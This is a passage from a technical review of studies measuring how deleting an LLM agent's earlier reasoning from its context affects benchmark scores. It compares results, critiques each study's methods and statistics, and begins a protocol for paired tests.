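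He and colleagues list training settings for one model that reasons between programs and one that doesn't, but none for a separate model that discards its earlier reasoning. Their training examples include the reasoning from previous steps. The variants that keep and discard earlier reasoning therefore probably use the same weights, and the one that discards it was probably tested on histories unlike those in its training examples. He and colleagues also don't make clear which trained model they compared. In the main results, the supervised model based on Qwen2.5-7B scores 25.8% on AIME 2025, the same as the variant that discards earlier reasoning, but neither of the trained reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-7B scores 30.0%, as the variant that keeps it does.

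The deletion may also have gone further than in the other tests. He and colleagues write that, when the reasoning is not kept, "only tool outputs" are passed on, which, taken literally, would remove the model's programs too. In their sample run, the model sets up an equation for the weight of a pizza, but misspells `import` in the program and gets a syntax error. If the program stays in the history, the model only has to correct one word, because the equation is already in the code, but if only the error message remains, it has to write the whole program again. He and colleagues do not specify whether the programs were deleted, so part of the gain could come from keeping the code.

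*AutoForge* comes closer to a fair comparison. Its agent starts from Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B and is trained in ten simulated environments, where it handles requests from a simulated user. The researchers overrode Qwen3's usual retention rule so that the model kept all its reasoning in both training and testing, then compared it with a version trained and tested under the usual rule. Each version therefore seems to have been tested with the same kind of history it was trained on, and the version that kept all its reasoning did better.

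This suggests that earlier reasoning can help even when a model has had the chance to learn to work without it. It is weak evidence about deleting reasoning after each tool call, though, because the comparison is between keeping all reasoning and following Qwen3's rule, which keeps the reasoning since the latest user message. AutoForge presents the scores only in a chart and calls the improvement significant without describing a statistical test.

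AutoForge's headline results don't isolate the effect of deleting reasoning. On the telecom part of Tau², the trained agent scored 76.3 and the original Qwen3 model scored 26.3, but the agent had gone through supervised training and reinforcement learning, and its harness kept all the reasoning. If the original model ran with the official Tau² code, which deletes reasoning, retention would account for an unknown part of the 50-point difference.

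### The results side by side

Positive effects mean that deletion lowered the score.

| Source and model | Benchmark | Reasoning removed | Runs per score | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, M2 | Five benchmarks | Probably all earlier steps | Not given | +2.2 to +23 points |
| OpenAI, o3 or o4-mini | SWE-bench | All earlier steps | Not given | About +3%, unit unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tau-bench retail | Earlier steps of the current user turn | Not given | +4.3 points |
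| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Tau² | Earlier steps of the current user turn | Five | +3 to +5 points |
| Cursor, GPT-5-Codex | Cursor Bench | Reasoning between tool calls | Not given | About +30%, unit unclear |
| Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified | All earlier steps | Two | −3.4 points |
| He and colleagues, trained Qwen model | AIME 2025 | All earlier steps, possibly programs too | Eight | +4.2 points |
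| *AutoForge*, trained Qwen3-30B | Agent tasks with simulated users | Earlier user turns only | Not given | Positive, shown only in a chart |

### What developers' own tests can show

MiniMax and OpenAI both published their figures on pages that urge programmers to use a particular interface. They chose which benchmarks to report and had a reason to leave out any on which deleting the reasoning made no difference. The published gains may therefore be larger than the average across all the tests they ran. Without run counts, readers also can't tell whether a difference is stable or due to chance.

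Developers have some advantages over outside testers. They can read the reasoning that their interfaces encrypt, they know which histories the model saw in training, and they can check that the "kept" condition keeps everything. An outside tester with a faulty harness might compare two conditions that both lose the reasoning and conclude that the reasoning has no value. Developers' tests are therefore good evidence that losing the reasoning can harm their model, but much weaker evidence of how many points another team would lose in a different harness.

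M2's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can check some of the claims by rerunning MiniMax's comparison. Repeating the Tau² test would be especially useful, because the 23-point difference is much larger than those found on similar tasks.

Academic researchers can have a stake in the outcome too. The AutoForge researchers and He and colleagues were promoting agents that keep their reasoning, and both groups found that keeping it helps. Lian and colleagues proposed replacing most of the old reasoning with digests, and they found that keeping all of it is harmful. Their result deserves the same caution as MiniMax's, although they disclose more about their setup, including the step limit, the context limit and the number of runs.

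Two more independent studies give mixed results. In Mouseli and Moayedi's sixteen-step test, with 300 runs per condition, keeping the full reasoning helped Qwen3-8B, but keeping only its visible notes did not. Keeping reasoning also raised the task success of the newer Qwen3.5-9B. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* reports no overall loss from deleting all earlier reasoning on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks.

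None of these tests covers the strongest closed models of late 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4), and there appears to be no other published test of step-level deletion on them. OpenAI's old method of comparing its two interfaces no longer works for some of its newer models, but a step-level deletion test should be possible on a Claude model with adaptive thinking. Until someone runs one, evaluators have to extrapolate from models that are about a year old or much smaller.

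The closest test on recent models shortens the reasoning instead of deleting it. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested DeepSeek, MiniMax, Kimi and Nemotron models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, half from Django and half from Sphinx. Before each new call, another model shortened every earlier block of reasoning. The shortened version had to remove repetition but keep all the facts, numbers, uncertainties and conclusions that mattered for a decision. In the billing example, it would keep the diagnosis in r₃ but state it in fewer words.

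The test therefore measures whether agents need the full wording of their reasoning. A model could do equally well with the rewritten version yet fail with no reasoning at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax got their reasoning back in their native format, while Kimi and Nemotron read theirs as tagged visible text in both conditions because their interface could not return it natively. The researchers kept only one result per task, so with 50 tasks, a single changed outcome moves a model's score by two points.

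## Scores when reasoning is deleted only between user turns

Deleting reasoning only between user turns leaves the current tool loop's reasoning intact, so these tests measure only the value of keeping reasoning from earlier requests. An effect near zero doesn't show that a harness can safely delete reasoning at every step, because a model might still fail if it lost its reasoning partway through a request.

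### Eight open-weight models on BFCL

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a test of eight open-weight models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It has 794 tasks. In each, a user makes two to eight requests, and the model carries them out with tools in a simulated environment, such as a file system. Some tasks add a long context, withhold a function the model needs, or leave out a detail the user should have given. BFCL's own program checks whether a session passes, based on the final state of the environment, the order of the calls, and the turns in which the model should have made no call.

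Each model worked under three conditions:

- The harness kept all reasoning.
- The harness deleted the reasoning from every finished user turn.
- The harness deleted the reasoning from only the first 40% of user turns, rounded down. A session with four requests lost the reasoning from one turn, and a session with eight lost it from three.

Li and colleagues ran every condition three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 runs. Five models attempted all 794 tasks, and three attempted a set of 200. The table shows the percentage of sessions that passed.

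| Model | Tasks | All kept | First 40% of turns deleted | All finished turns deleted | Deletion effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 200 | 51.8 | 14.7 | 0.5 | +51.3 (+47.2 to +55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 200 | 19.2 | 6.3 | 2.7 | +16.5 (+13.1 to +20.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 794 | 29.1 | 23.8 | 27.8 | +1.3 (−1.3 to +3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 200 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 | −0.1 (−4.3 to +4.1) |
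| Qwen3-32B | 794 | 40.3 | 39.2 | 40.5 | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 794 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 34.9 | −0.5 (−3.2 to +2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 794 | 34.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 794 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

Two models' scores fell sharply, and the other six barely changed. Model size does not predict the loss, since the three models with 32 billion parameters had effects of −0.2, +1.3 and +51.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to deletion is a property of the particular model version, at least when the tasks and scoring method are fixed, and they propose screening each new model with a short test.

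The loss also depends on the kind of task. Baichuan-M2 lost 64.7 points on ordinary tasks but only 7.8 on tasks with a missing function. After its reasoning was deleted, it solved almost nothing of either kind, so it lost nearly its whole score on both. The second loss was smaller because its score on those tasks was already low.

The small effects are less certain than the intervals suggest. With all its reasoning kept, Qwen3-8B solved 231 of the 794 tasks (29%) in one run and 302 (38%) in another, so the 3.1-point gain for Qwen3-14B could easily be chance. GLM-Z1-32B lost 10 points in an earlier test on 40 tasks, but only 1.3 on the full set.

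The gain for R1-Distill-14B is also weak evidence that deletion helps. This small model, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, solved only 17 of 1,852 sessions when its reasoning was kept. Li and colleagues excluded another 530 sessions as invalid. The model may have struggled mainly with the format of tool calls. *`server`: fix tool-call of DeepSeek R1 Qwen, return reasoning_content*, a change to the llama.cpp program for running models locally, describes R1's official template as broken. It also makes the program accept various wrong tags that the 7B and 32B versions of R1-Distill use to open tool calls.

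The paper's count of 632 valid sessions for Baichuan-M2 with partial deletion can't be right, because 200 tasks with three runs each allow only 600. An error of that size would hardly change the result. The session logs could explain the discrepancy, but they are available only on request.

### Deleting part of the history

Li and colleagues tested whether the amount of deleted reasoning matters by removing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of Qwen3-32B's earlier reasoning on 200 tasks. In another run they removed a random half. The scores ranged from 53.0% to 56.5%, and full deletion lowered the score by 1.5 points, or three tasks. But deleting all the reasoning had made no difference to this model on the full benchmark, so deleting part of it was unlikely to make one either. The same test on Baichuan-M2 would have been more informative.

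The runs in which the harness deleted reasoning from only the first 40% of turns come closer to such a test. Baichuan-M2 lost 37.1 points in them, nearly three-quarters of its loss from full deletion. GLM-Z1-32B unexpectedly lost more from partial deletion (5.3 points) than from full deletion (1.3 points).

If missing information were the only problem, deleting more reasoning should do at least as much harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the switch itself causes some of the harm. A history in which only some turns contain reasoning may confuse a model more than one with no reasoning at all. Agents can encounter such histories in practice, for example when they continue working after compaction has cleared the older reasoning.

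### Rebuilding, looping and silent failure

Li and colleagues also compared the tool calls that the models made on the same task in different conditions. They describe three kinds of behaviour after deletion:

- **Rebuilding the lost work.** On one task, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 calls with its reasoning kept. With the reasoning deleted it needed 410 calls, but it still passed.
- **Looping.** In one session with partial deletion, R1-Distill-14B requested the same directory listing 418 times. The share of its sessions with at least one repeated call rose from 16.8% to 66.4% under partial deletion, but only to 22.7% under full deletion.
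- **Silent failure.** Baichuan-M2 and GLM-Z1-9B tended to give up early, without an error and without a large rise in repeated calls.

On a task with a missing parameter, Baichuan-M2 with its reasoning kept made four calls and left the environment in the correct state. With its reasoning fully or partially deleted, it failed silently, changing to the directory `temp` and then doing nothing more.

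A score alone would not show the extra calls made in rebuilding deleted reasoning, since a session that passes after 410 calls scores the same as one that passes after 6. It is unclear how often rebuilding takes that many calls. Li and colleagues write that Qwen3-8B made more calls after deletion, but they give no average. The share of its sessions with a repeated call rose only from 44.4% to 46.1%, so the model often repeated calls even without deletion, and the 410-call session may have been an unlucky run.

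A more serious problem is that their explanation of looping contradicts their description of the experiment. They write that the model repeats "calls whose record vanished with the trace", where the trace is the reasoning. But they also say that only the reasoning is deleted and that all the calls and results stay in the history. Either the explanation is wrong or the harness deleted more than it should have.

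### What could reduce a model's score to nearly zero

Baichuan-M2 passed half its sessions with its reasoning kept but only 3 of 573 with it deleted. The form of the history seems to have caused this drop, and missing information is an unlikely cause. Qwen3-8B, which has a quarter as many parameters, still solved 35% of the sessions after deletion, so the visible requests, calls and results contain enough information to complete many of these tasks.

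M2 may have stopped reasoning. Baichuan describes it as a medical model built on Qwen2.5-32B, and its template can turn thinking on, turn it off, or leave the choice to the model. If the model had the choice, a history full of replies without reasoning might have led it to skip reasoning too. It would then have had neither old nor new reasoning to use, and old reasoning helps more when a model isn't producing any new reasoning. In a follow-up test, Mouseli and Moayedi made models act with and without fresh reasoning. Without it, keeping the earlier reasoning prevented an extra 3.5 violations per 100 decisions for Qwen3-8B and 8.25 for Qwen3.5-9B.

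Baichuan's model card also has no instructions for tool calling, so the model may be easy to disrupt in a test like BFCL.

A formatting fault could produce the same score. If a model writes its tool call before it closes its reasoning, a program that deletes everything up to the closing tag would also delete the call, and the next prompt would contain a tool result with no call before it. The template that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) supplies for GLM-Z1 could also lose information, because it prints tool results only if the harness labels them "observation" and omits those with the more common label "tool". GLM-Z1-32B's score of 29% suggests that Li and colleagues avoided this problem.

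vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a formatting fault that affected Kimi K2. The server silently dropped a setting that tells the template to open the assistant's turn, so the model received a prompt with no sign that it should begin its reply, and its tool calls went wrong.

Baichuan-M2 lost 47 to 54 points in each of its three runs, so chance is an implausible explanation, but a fault in the harness would also recur in every run. Scores for each user turn would help to identify the cause. During the first user turn there is no earlier reasoning to delete, so Baichuan-M2 should do equally well in every condition. If it failed in that turn, the harness must be at fault. The paper doesn't report in which user turn the model changed to `temp` and stopped responding. Publishing one complete prompt from each condition would also help.

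An evaluator whose harness builds the same prompts would see the same collapse. But because its cause is unknown, the 51.3-point drop can't yet be used to measure how much Baichuan-M2 benefits from the content of its earlier reasoning.

### A gain for Qwen3 on the same benchmark

Li and colleagues found no benefit for Qwen3-8B from keeping its earlier reasoning. However, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* reports that keeping it improved scores by about 3–5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same multi-turn tasks, averaged over three seeds.

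A diagram in the Amazon researchers' paper shows a stripped prompt with the first request, a tool call, its results, the model's answer and the second request, but no reasoning. So the Amazon researchers, like Li and colleagues, removed reasoning from finished user turns. But the diagram stops where the second turn begins, and the paper doesn't specify whether the model could see its new reasoning between tool calls in that turn. If it couldn't, part of the gain comes from keeping reasoning between tool calls, which Li and colleagues always did.

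The prompts with reasoning kept may differ even more. The diagram in the Amazon paper shows the first turn's reasoning still present when the second request arrives. According to Hugging Face, Qwen3's official template would have removed it, so the researchers must have changed the template or worked around it.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, write that they passed every request through each model's official template. If they left Qwen3's template unchanged, it removed the old reasoning in all three conditions, so the model received the same prompt whether the harness had kept or deleted the reasoning. Any difference in scores would then be due to chance. This would explain why they found effects close to zero for all three Qwen3 models, and why Qwen3-32B's scores stayed flat when they varied how much reasoning they deleted.

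Other results suggest that they did change at least some templates. Zhipu AI's template for GLM-Z1 removes the reasoning from every earlier message, even inside a tool loop. The model card, *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, recommends this to reduce interference. The template for the 32B version of R1-Distill does the same, as the programmer jamesbraza pointed out in a discussion on Hugging Face. If they had not changed GLM-Z1's template, GLM-Z1-9B would have received identical prompts in every condition and could hardly have lost 16.5 points. Qwen3-8B also repeated itself less under partial deletion, in 37.0% of sessions instead of 44.4%, a larger change than identical prompts would normally produce.

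Li and colleagues don't say whether they altered any template, so their Qwen3 results could mean either that Qwen3 works equally well without its old reasoning or that this reasoning was never in its input.

The two papers may also disagree less than they seem to. The Amazon researchers don't say whether their 3–5% gain is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of that size on a score of 34 would be only 1 to 2 points, which is inside Li and colleagues' interval for Qwen3-8B, while a gain of 3–5 percentage points would be just outside it. Either way, the effect is small compared with that of the instructions. When the Amazon researchers rewrote BFCL's system prompt, Qwen3-4B's score on the same tasks rose from 22.7 to 37.2.

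### Older models and newer defaults

Li and colleagues tested eight models, none of which was a frontier model in November 2026. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 and GLM-Z1 models date from April 2025, when their developers expected reasoning from earlier turns to be deleted.

Many developers have since moved towards keeping reasoning from earlier user turns. According to the retention rules Fireworks lists for fine-tuning, GLM 5.1 and 5.2 drop this reasoning by default, while GLM 5.3 keeps it. Kimi K2.5 can only drop it, K2.6 allows either, and K2.7 Code can only keep it. Models intended to keep their reasoning may depend on it more than older models do, but Li and colleagues' results can't show whether they do. No one appears to have published a test of either this kind of deletion or step-level deletion on the strongest closed models.

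### Keeping reasoning in ordinary conversation

Chen and colleagues ran 2,613 conversations in which Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the newer models, kept its earlier reasoning. The model replied once to each user message and called no tools, so each user turn was a single step. Deleting reasoning after each turn would therefore remove the same text as deleting it after each step.

The table gives the average over three repeats, with the standard deviation between them. Higher is better throughout.

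| Task | Measure | Earlier reasoning deleted | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with private social goals | Goal score | 8.19 ± 0.12 | 8.01 ± 0.23 |
| Emotional support | Overall preference, 0 to 4 | 1.69 ± 0.02 | 1.61 ± 0.003 |
| Persuading someone to donate | Dollars, up to 2 | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Haggling as a buyer | Price relative to target | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.02 |

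Keeping the reasoning lowered three of the four averages and raised the one for haggling. Only the drop in emotional support and the gain in haggling stand out from the variation between repeats, and they are about equally clear. The one-cent drop in donations is too small to matter.

A language model scored the emotional support, whereas the haggling score follows directly from the agreed price.

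Keeping old reasoning may help more in haggling because a model playing the buyer has plans that it can't reveal. The most it will offer appears only in its reasoning, so if that reasoning is deleted, it has to decide again at every message. A model playing a supporter has less to hide, and its visible replies already contain most of what it needs to remember.

A model's earlier text can also mislead it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gave models mathematical word problems one detail at a time and found that removing their earlier replies could improve their answers. In one case, the model invented a detail that then appeared in several later turns. In another, the model carried faulty reasoning from turn to turn until it concluded that the problem was impossible. These experiments removed the model's answers as well as its reasoning, so they don't show how much of the harm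 came from the reasoning alone.

With its earlier reasoning in context, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote less new reasoning per reply in role-play and emotional support, but more in persuasion and haggling. Chen and colleagues could not repeat the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because that model keeps earlier reasoning only when a conversation has tools.

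## Why deletion hurts some runs and helps others

In published tests, deleting earlier reasoning has cost one model 51 points and gained another about four. Four explanations could account for this range:

- The deleted reasoning contained a conclusion that the model had not recorded anywhere else.
- The model trained on one kind of history, with or without its old reasoning, and the test gave it the other kind.
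- Old reasoning takes up context and can carry a mistake forward, so removing it helps.
- A changed history changes the next action, and the difference grows over the rest of the run.

More than one of these can apply to the same run.

### Conclusions that exist only in the reasoning

Once the agent in the billing example has edited `dates.py`, deleting r₃ should matter much less. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WorkBuddyBench, a benchmark of long coding, office, security and web tasks. The researchers stopped an office task partway, changed which reasoning the history contained, and let the agent continue. A rule-based check then scored the result.

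| Reasoning left in the history | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest step's | 0.872 |
| All except the latest step's | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

The agent did as well with only its latest reasoning as with all of it, but did worse without the latest. Clearing the reasoning made no difference once the relevant code was on disk (0.759 either way).

The order of these scores fits the explanation, but their exact values are unreliable. With all reasoning deleted, the agent scored 0.675 here but 0.815 in the earlier comparison, which apparently used the same office state. That 14-point gap is larger than the 11-point loss from removing the latest reasoning. The agent averaged 5.33 further requests in one condition and 7.33 in another, which suggests only about three runs per condition.

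The researchers also examined 265 points, from 31 tasks, at which their software shortened the history. At 52 of them, the agent had a plan or conclusion that existed only in its reasoning, and in 67.3% of these cases it later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or changed its plan. The rate was 36.2% at the other 213 points, where no conclusion existed only in the reasoning.

Comparing points within the same task shrinks the difference to 19.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 37.1. Even this may overstate the effect of storage, because early in a task an agent has written little down and also has more steps left in which to change its plan.

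A simple classifier could predict the later rework from the internal state of a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, as it read the same history. Given one point that led to rework and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first higher 84% of the time. So the history contains signs that rework is coming, but they could reflect a hard task as easily as a conclusion that was never written down.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran a larger test with the same agent model, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used two harnesses: Mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line, and Trae agent, which also has tools for viewing and editing files. The table gives the number of tasks solved and the change in median run length.

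| What the harness deleted | Mini-SWE-agent | Trae agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All reasoning, immediately | 75, runs 105% longer | 77, runs 35% longer |
| All reasoning, after two steps | 74, runs 11% longer | 72, runs 4% shorter |
| All tool results, after two steps | 69, runs 19% longer | 70, runs 73% longer |
| Reasoning, tool calls and results, after two steps | 59, runs 98% longer | 43, median run reached the 200-step limit |

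Deleting the latest reasoning did not make the agents fail more tasks, but it made them work longer and reread content 1.9 times as often. Deleting only the older reasoning had no reliable effect on either measure. As in the office test, the latest reasoning mattered most, although here the agents had enough steps to make up for losing it.

In the last row, the agent loses the tool results along with its reasoning. An agent that still has the tool results can work out its conclusions again, and one that still has its reasoning may not need the old results. With both removed, the agent solved 14 fewer tasks in one harness and 32 fewer in the other. Part of that drop may come from the missing tool calls, since the agent could no longer see which commands it had run.

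An agent can also recover evidence from its environment. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* describes another test, in which a command had failed with an error message. With the message in the history, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine trials. When the researchers hid the message, the agent ran another command in all nine and got the same error again. Recovering the message took one extra step, but some evidence takes far longer to recover, such as the output of a test suite that runs for an hour.

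Reasoning also stays useful for different lengths of time. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by Qwen3.5-9B in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They removed all the reasoning after a chosen step and had the model produce each later action without reasoning again. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported several.

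Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to skip new reasoning whenever its earlier reasoning was sufficient. It skipped 70% of steps in ScienceWorld and 56% in WebShop, but only 6% in a task that required searching for facts, where each result brought new information to interpret. A model that often acts without fresh reasoning probably depends more on what it wrote earlier, because it doesn't stop to rebuild a missing plan, though they didn't test this by deleting old reasoning from a working agent. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-system test also suggests this, since earlier reasoning helped more there when the model wrote none at the current step.

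### Histories unlike those in training

As noted earlier, a model may also do badly after deletion because the history looks unfamiliar. Training one model with its earlier reasoning and another without would show how much of the loss this explains. Let S(kept, deleted) be the score of a model trained with reasoning kept and tested with it deleted. The deletion effect for the model trained with reasoning then has two parts:

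S(kept, kept) − S(kept, deleted) = [S(kept, kept) − S(deleted, deleted)] + [S(deleted, deleted) − S(kept, deleted)]

The first bracket is the value of earlier reasoning when each model receives the kind of history it trained on. The second is the drop in score caused by an unfamiliar history, since both models work without their earlier reasoning but only one was trained to do so. Suppose the scores are 60 for S(kept, kept), 56 for S(deleted, deleted) and 48 for S(kept, deleted). Deletion then lowers the score by 12 points, 4 from losing the value of the reasoning (60 − 56) and 8 from the unfamiliar history (56 − 48). An evaluator who tests only the model trained with its reasoning kept sees 60 and 48, and can't tell how much of the drop comes from each.

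The training studies described earlier each cover only part of this equation. *AutoForge* comes closest to measuring the first bracket, while He and colleagues probably measured the left-hand side. They attribute the benefit they found to the model keeping its constraints and partial conclusions instead of having to reconstruct them from tool outputs. However, an unfamiliar history could have produced the same scores.

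Lian and colleagues designed their training to address this problem. Their agent sees its full reasoning for only the last few steps, whereas ordinary training on a complete run would let the model read all of it. They therefore split each training run into separate examples, one per step, each with exactly the history the agent would have at that point. Their published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same data without this change, so it doesn't show how much the change helped.

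*PACT* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using models with an expert's solution in the context during some updates. The solution is absent when the model is in use. To keep the model from relying on it, *PACT* trains on a share of the prompts without the solution and reports that this helps. The risk is similar when the missing text is the model's own reasoning rather than an expert's work.

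Some results don't fit this explanation. GLM-Z1-9B lost 16.5 points without its earlier reasoning in the test by Li and colleagues, although its official template strips that reasoning and its developer presumably expected the model to work without it. Qwen3's template strips reasoning from finished user turns, yet one of the two BFCL studies found a small gain from keeping it. A model's template therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond to deletion, and developers seldom describe the histories they used in training.

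Li and colleagues suggest a related cause, that old reasoning helps more by keeping the model on course than by storing facts. Some models did worse with part of their reasoning deleted than with all of it deleted. Both explanations fit this result, because a history that switches format midway interrupts the reasoning the model was following and may also be the least familiar kind of history.

### Old reasoning as a burden

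Deletion can help if the old reasoning is wrong. Suppose r₂ in the billing example had blamed `parse_date`. If r₂ stayed in the history, the model might keep adjusting the parser. Deleting it would make the model look at the evidence again, and the model might then notice the time zone. Earlier reasoning can also push other material out of a small context window or make that material harder to find.

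In the test by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored lower when its reasoning was kept, which fits this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a context of about 262,000 tokens, four times as large as in that test. Deleting some or all of the reasoning older than two steps changed the number of tasks solved by between −5 and +4 across 14 settings. Some Trae agent runs became up to 15% shorter. Keeping old reasoning therefore did little harm to this model's performance when the context was large.

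A much larger benefit appears in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, whose main proposal is a method for pruning reasoning. After each step, a second model estimates how predictable each paragraph of the new reasoning is, and the software removes the most predictable 80% of paragraphs. On all 260 tasks, pruning raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.718. The gain came entirely from one kind of task:

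| Domain | Tasks | Unpruned | Pruned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 77.0 | 70.6 | −6.4 |
| Office | 50 | 81.8 | 77.6 | −4.2 |
| Security | 60 | 47.8 | 70.7 | +22.9 |
| Web | 70 | 72.1 | 69.9 | −2.2 |

On the tasks other than security, the average score falls by 4.4 points with pruning. Even that fall is uncertain, because pruning raised the score on 63 of these 200 tasks and lowered it on 70.

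On a set of 80 tasks, deleting all the reasoning raised the score by 9.1 points, from the baseline's 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain again came from security tasks. The pruning method gained 11.1 points on these 80 tasks but only 1.9 on the full benchmark. Its web score rose by 19.5 points on 20 tasks but fell by 2.2 on 70, so a domain score from 20 tasks is a poor guide to the whole domain.

Chance could produce some of these differences. In Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues' five runs without deletion, the same model solved 71 to 76 of 100 tasks in one harness and 74 to 76 in the other, even at temperature zero, the least random setting. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* used temperature 1 and reports no repeat runs of the benchmark. If the score on each task varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a rough guess, two single runs would usually differ by no more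 than about 5 points on 260 tasks, 9 on 80 and 11 on 60.

By that estimate, the 1.9-point gain could easily be noise, and the 9.1-point gain is borderline. The security gain is too large to be ordinary noise, since pruning improved 39 of the 60 tasks and worsened only 12, but it may come from a problem with the baseline. On the 80-task set, all seven ways of removing reasoning raised the security score by 17 to 29 points. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised it by 20 points, almost as much as deleting all of them, and it is hard to see how such a small cut could remove a burden that large.

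The baseline may have come from a different set of runs. The paper gives the baseline's full-benchmark scores to three decimal places and the pruned scores to six, as if the baseline came from an earlier table. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, pruning gained 19.5 points on security, while no other context-management method gained more than 3.4. A change in the harness, the model server or the grading between the two sets of runs could explain this pattern.

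Comparing the deletion runs with each other avoids relying on the doubtful baseline. The run with a random 5% of its reasoning deleted scored 68.0, and the run with all of it deleted scored 71.8. The 3.8-point difference is within the estimated noise, so the experiment provides little evidence that deletion helps or harms DeepSeek-V4-Flash on these tasks.

### How one changed action alters the rest of a run

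Each action determines what the agent sees next, so a small difference can grow. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* gives an upper limit on this growth. If deletion changes the next action with a probability of at most ε at each of K steps, then the probability that the whole run differs is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ

With ε at 2% and K at 50, the limit is 64%. A different run can still reach the right answer. If the files and tool results already contain everything the agent needs, ε is zero and deletion changes nothing, which is the storage explanation in mathematical form.

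One experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how often deletion changes the model's next output. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B histories with and without reasoning, then copied its internal state from the case with reasoning into the case without it, one layer at a time. Copying an early layer restored only about 5% of the difference between the two predictions, but the most likely next token still matched the one predicted with reasoning in 68% of 47 samples. So deletion probably changed the most likely token in about a third of them. A changed token doesn't always mean a changed action, and a different model did the tasks.

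The total number of tokens also doesn't fall steadily as more reasoning is deleted. On the 80-task set, deleting a random 10% of the reasoning tokens cut total input by 60.5%, while deleting 20% cut it by 44.0% and deleting all of it cut it by 63.6%. The researchers call this "trajectory amplification" and attribute it to the agent taking a different route. That is plausible, but these savings are measured against the same doubtful baseline. Two identical runs at temperature 1 would also diverge, so without repeat runs nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from deletion.

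Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues have stronger evidence on run length because they have five baseline runs for each harness. In Mini-SWE-agent, immediately deleting the reasoning from a random 75% of steps lengthened the median run by 13%, while deleting it from every step lengthened it by 105%. The increase may have been much smaller at 75% because the model often still had some recent reasoning to work from. The model also wrote up to five times as much reasoning per step after immediate deletion, so a run could use more tokens even though the harness removed old text.

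Deleting reasoning can lower scores by making runs longer if the evaluation has a tight step limit. The median Mini-SWE-agent run took 31.5 steps without deletion and about 65 with all reasoning deleted immediately. The limit was 200, so most runs had enough steps to finish. With a limit of 50, more than half of the runs with reasoning deleted would have reached it, and the evaluation might have shown a large drop in score instead of none.

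### Features that predict a large effect

The table lists features an evaluator can look for before running a test. "Measured" means an experiment varied the feature, although often with only one model or a few runs. The table omits model size because it did not predict the effect in Li and colleagues' test.

| Feature | Likely result of deletion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's conclusions are not yet in files, tool calls or visible text | Larger loss | Measured in a few fixed states by *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* |
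| The harness deletes the latest reasoning as well as older reasoning | Longer runs, sometimes a lower score | Measured by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues and in the office test |
| The history also lacks old tool calls and results | Larger loss | Measured by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, with one run per setting |
| The model often acts without fresh reasoning | Larger loss | Measured by Mouseli and Moayedi in a toy file system; inferred elsewhere |
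| The task takes many steps | Larger loss | Measured in the same toy file system; inferred elsewhere |
| The step limit is tight | Larger loss | Inferred from the longer runs |
| Lost evidence is slow or impossible to obtain again | Larger loss | Inferred |
| The model trained with its earlier reasoning in the history | Larger loss | Inferred; some results disagree |
| The reasoning is long and the context window small | Smaller loss or a gain | Inferred from the result of Lian and colleagues |
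| The early reasoning contains a mistake | Smaller loss or a gain | Inferred for agents with tools |

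## Measuring the effect for a given model and benchmark

To measure how much deleting the reasoning affects a particular model on a particular benchmark, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with the reasoning kept and with it deleted. The features that tend to make deletion hurt performance don't determine the size of the effect.

### A paired test

In a paired test, the evaluator runs every task under both settings and compares the two results for each task. This prevents differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect.

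1. Write down the exact deletion rule. If each task has a single instruction, compare keeping all reasoning with step-level deletion. If there are several user messages, add turn-level deletion as a separate condition.
2. Fix the model version, host, system prompt, tools, chat template, temperature, reasoning effort and limits. Set the effort explicitly, because Inspect otherwise leaves it to the provider's default.
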